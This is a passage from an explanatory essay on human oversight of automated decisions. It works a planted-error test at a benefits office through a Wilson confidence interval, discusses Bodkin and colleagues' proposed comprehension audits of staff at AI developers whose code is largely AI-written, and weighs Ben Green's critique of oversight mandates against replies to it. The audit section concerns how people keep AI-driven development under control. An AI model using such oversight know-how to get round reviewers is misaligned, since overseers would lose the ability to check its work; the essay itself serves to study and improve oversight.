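Suppose the benefits office takes 400 closed cases whose correct outcome it knows, and replaces the software's recommendation with a wrong one in 40 of them. It mixes these cases into the caseworkers' normal work and makes sure no letters go out for them. The caseworkers overrule 12 of the 40 wrong recommendations, so the catch rate is 30%.

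With only 40 errors, chance could easily have made the figure higher or lower. A standard formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the catch rate (0.30), n is the number of planted errors (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is centered at 0.318 with a margin of 0.137, so the true catch rate is plausibly between about 18% and 45%. With 160 planted errors and the same 30% catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 23–38%.

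Because the whole interval lies below 50%, the office can no longer claim that its caseworkers catch most errors of this kind. Signatures, however many, could not provide equally strong evidence that they do. The office can also roughly estimate how many errors reach applicants. If the caseworkers overruled six wrong recommendations in their real cases that month, and they catch 30% of errors, there were probably about 20 wrong recommendations in total (6/0.30), of which 14 reached applicants. The ends of the interval give a total between about 13 and 33.

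This estimate assumes that the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones. A recommendation that ignores an applicant's three children is easier to catch than one that relies on an outdated rent figure. If the office planted mostly obvious errors, the catch rate for real errors is lower than 30%, and more applicants got wrong letters than estimated.

The result doesn't show which caseworkers are careless. If eight people each saw five planted errors, one person could have caught only one through bad luck. If a few people missed nearly all of theirs, the misses were not independent and the interval should be wider. The result also doesn't show why people missed errors. They may have trusted the software too much, had two minutes per case, or been unable to see the document that contradicted the recommendation. Better training would help only with the first of these problems.

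A 30% catch rate also can't prove that nobody reviewed a particular applicant's case, or that the decision was wrong. The applicant's lawyer could use the figure to argue that the office should review the case again.

The office also has to count how often caseworkers overrule correct recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors. It should expect the test to change behaviour, because people who know that some recommendations are false will probably look harder. That is useful if the testing continues, but a single test would give a misleading picture of how carefully they normally check. Errors may also be more common in the test (one in ten) than in normal work, and people tend to miss rare problems more often than frequent ones.

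### Asking reviewers to explain

A planted-error test requires someone to know the right answers in advance, which is rarely possible for new research or a large program. Bodkin and colleagues propose a different test for companies that develop advanced AI. They say three leading developers report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of finished work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and question the people responsible, who may not use AI during the meeting. Each key aspect has to be understood by at least one person on the team. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behavior and how they did the work, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field knows. If the team fails, it stops developing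 that piece of work until it fixes the problem, and repeated failures have wider consequences.

The audits resemble the oral exams that some universities now give students about their own code. They would test the second of the three claims much better than a log does, because people who have examined the work should be able to explain it. They would also expose a weakness in some published measures of human involvement. Bodkin and colleagues point to Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, a category in which a person supervises, corrects and approves. They argue that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work.

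In their data, leading open-source AI projects now produce more code with fewer human review comments per line. This supports their diagnosis more than their remedy, audits, which they expect to make staff more careful. They cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. But an engineer can understand a design perfectly and still miss a mistake in it, so audits can't replace measuring how many errors people catch.

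### Can oversight rules do harm?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight often makes things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Requiring oversight anyway lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial system, because the reviewer appears to make it safe. When the system harms someone, the vendor can blame the agency for how it used the tool, and the agency can blame the reviewer.

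He proposes overseeing the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification through a democratic process. A Slate article he co-wrote, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), warns policymakers against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote.

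The argument still applies to current policy. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in new American rules, from the White House's framework to state bills.

One reply to Green's point about legitimacy is that the law no longer accepts a reviewer's mere presence. Uber's claim about its team in Kraków did not protect it, and neither the CJEU nor the ICO treats a human click as enough. This weakens Green's point, but only for cases that reach a court or regulator. The Amsterdam drivers had a union's support, but most people who get an automated refusal have neither that nor any way to see how the reviewer worked.

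Johann Laux offers another reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He accepts that overseers can be incompetent or biased, and proposes designing institutions on the assumption that they will be, through measures such as collective decisions, limited terms and a right to challenge overseers in court. Experiments also suggest that people's ability to oversee is not fixed, since they respond differently to automated advice when they are held accountable or record their own judgement before seeing it. Green could answer that few agencies use such methods, and that those that do should publish the results.

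A third reply is that people who contest a decision need a person who can listen to them and change it. The Uber drivers complained partly that nobody had heard them before their accounts closed. Reviewing a decision after someone objects is easier to do well than confirming thousands of recommendations, because the person objecting usually points out what is wrong.

Some of Green's critics and supporters agree that a good reviewer cannot make up for a bad system. The Dutch data protection authority made the same point in its draft guidelines, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It warned that a long list of questions about the reviewer could distract from whether the decision itself, or using an algorithm to make it, is unethical. In its example, a civil servant used to assess a family's finances by talking to them at home, but an online form has replaced the visit. An assessor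 who studies every form carefully still cannot learn anything the form leaves out.

Under Green's proposal, the benefits office would have to run the planted-error test before buying the software and publicly defend a catch rate of 30%. It could also choose not to use the software at all.
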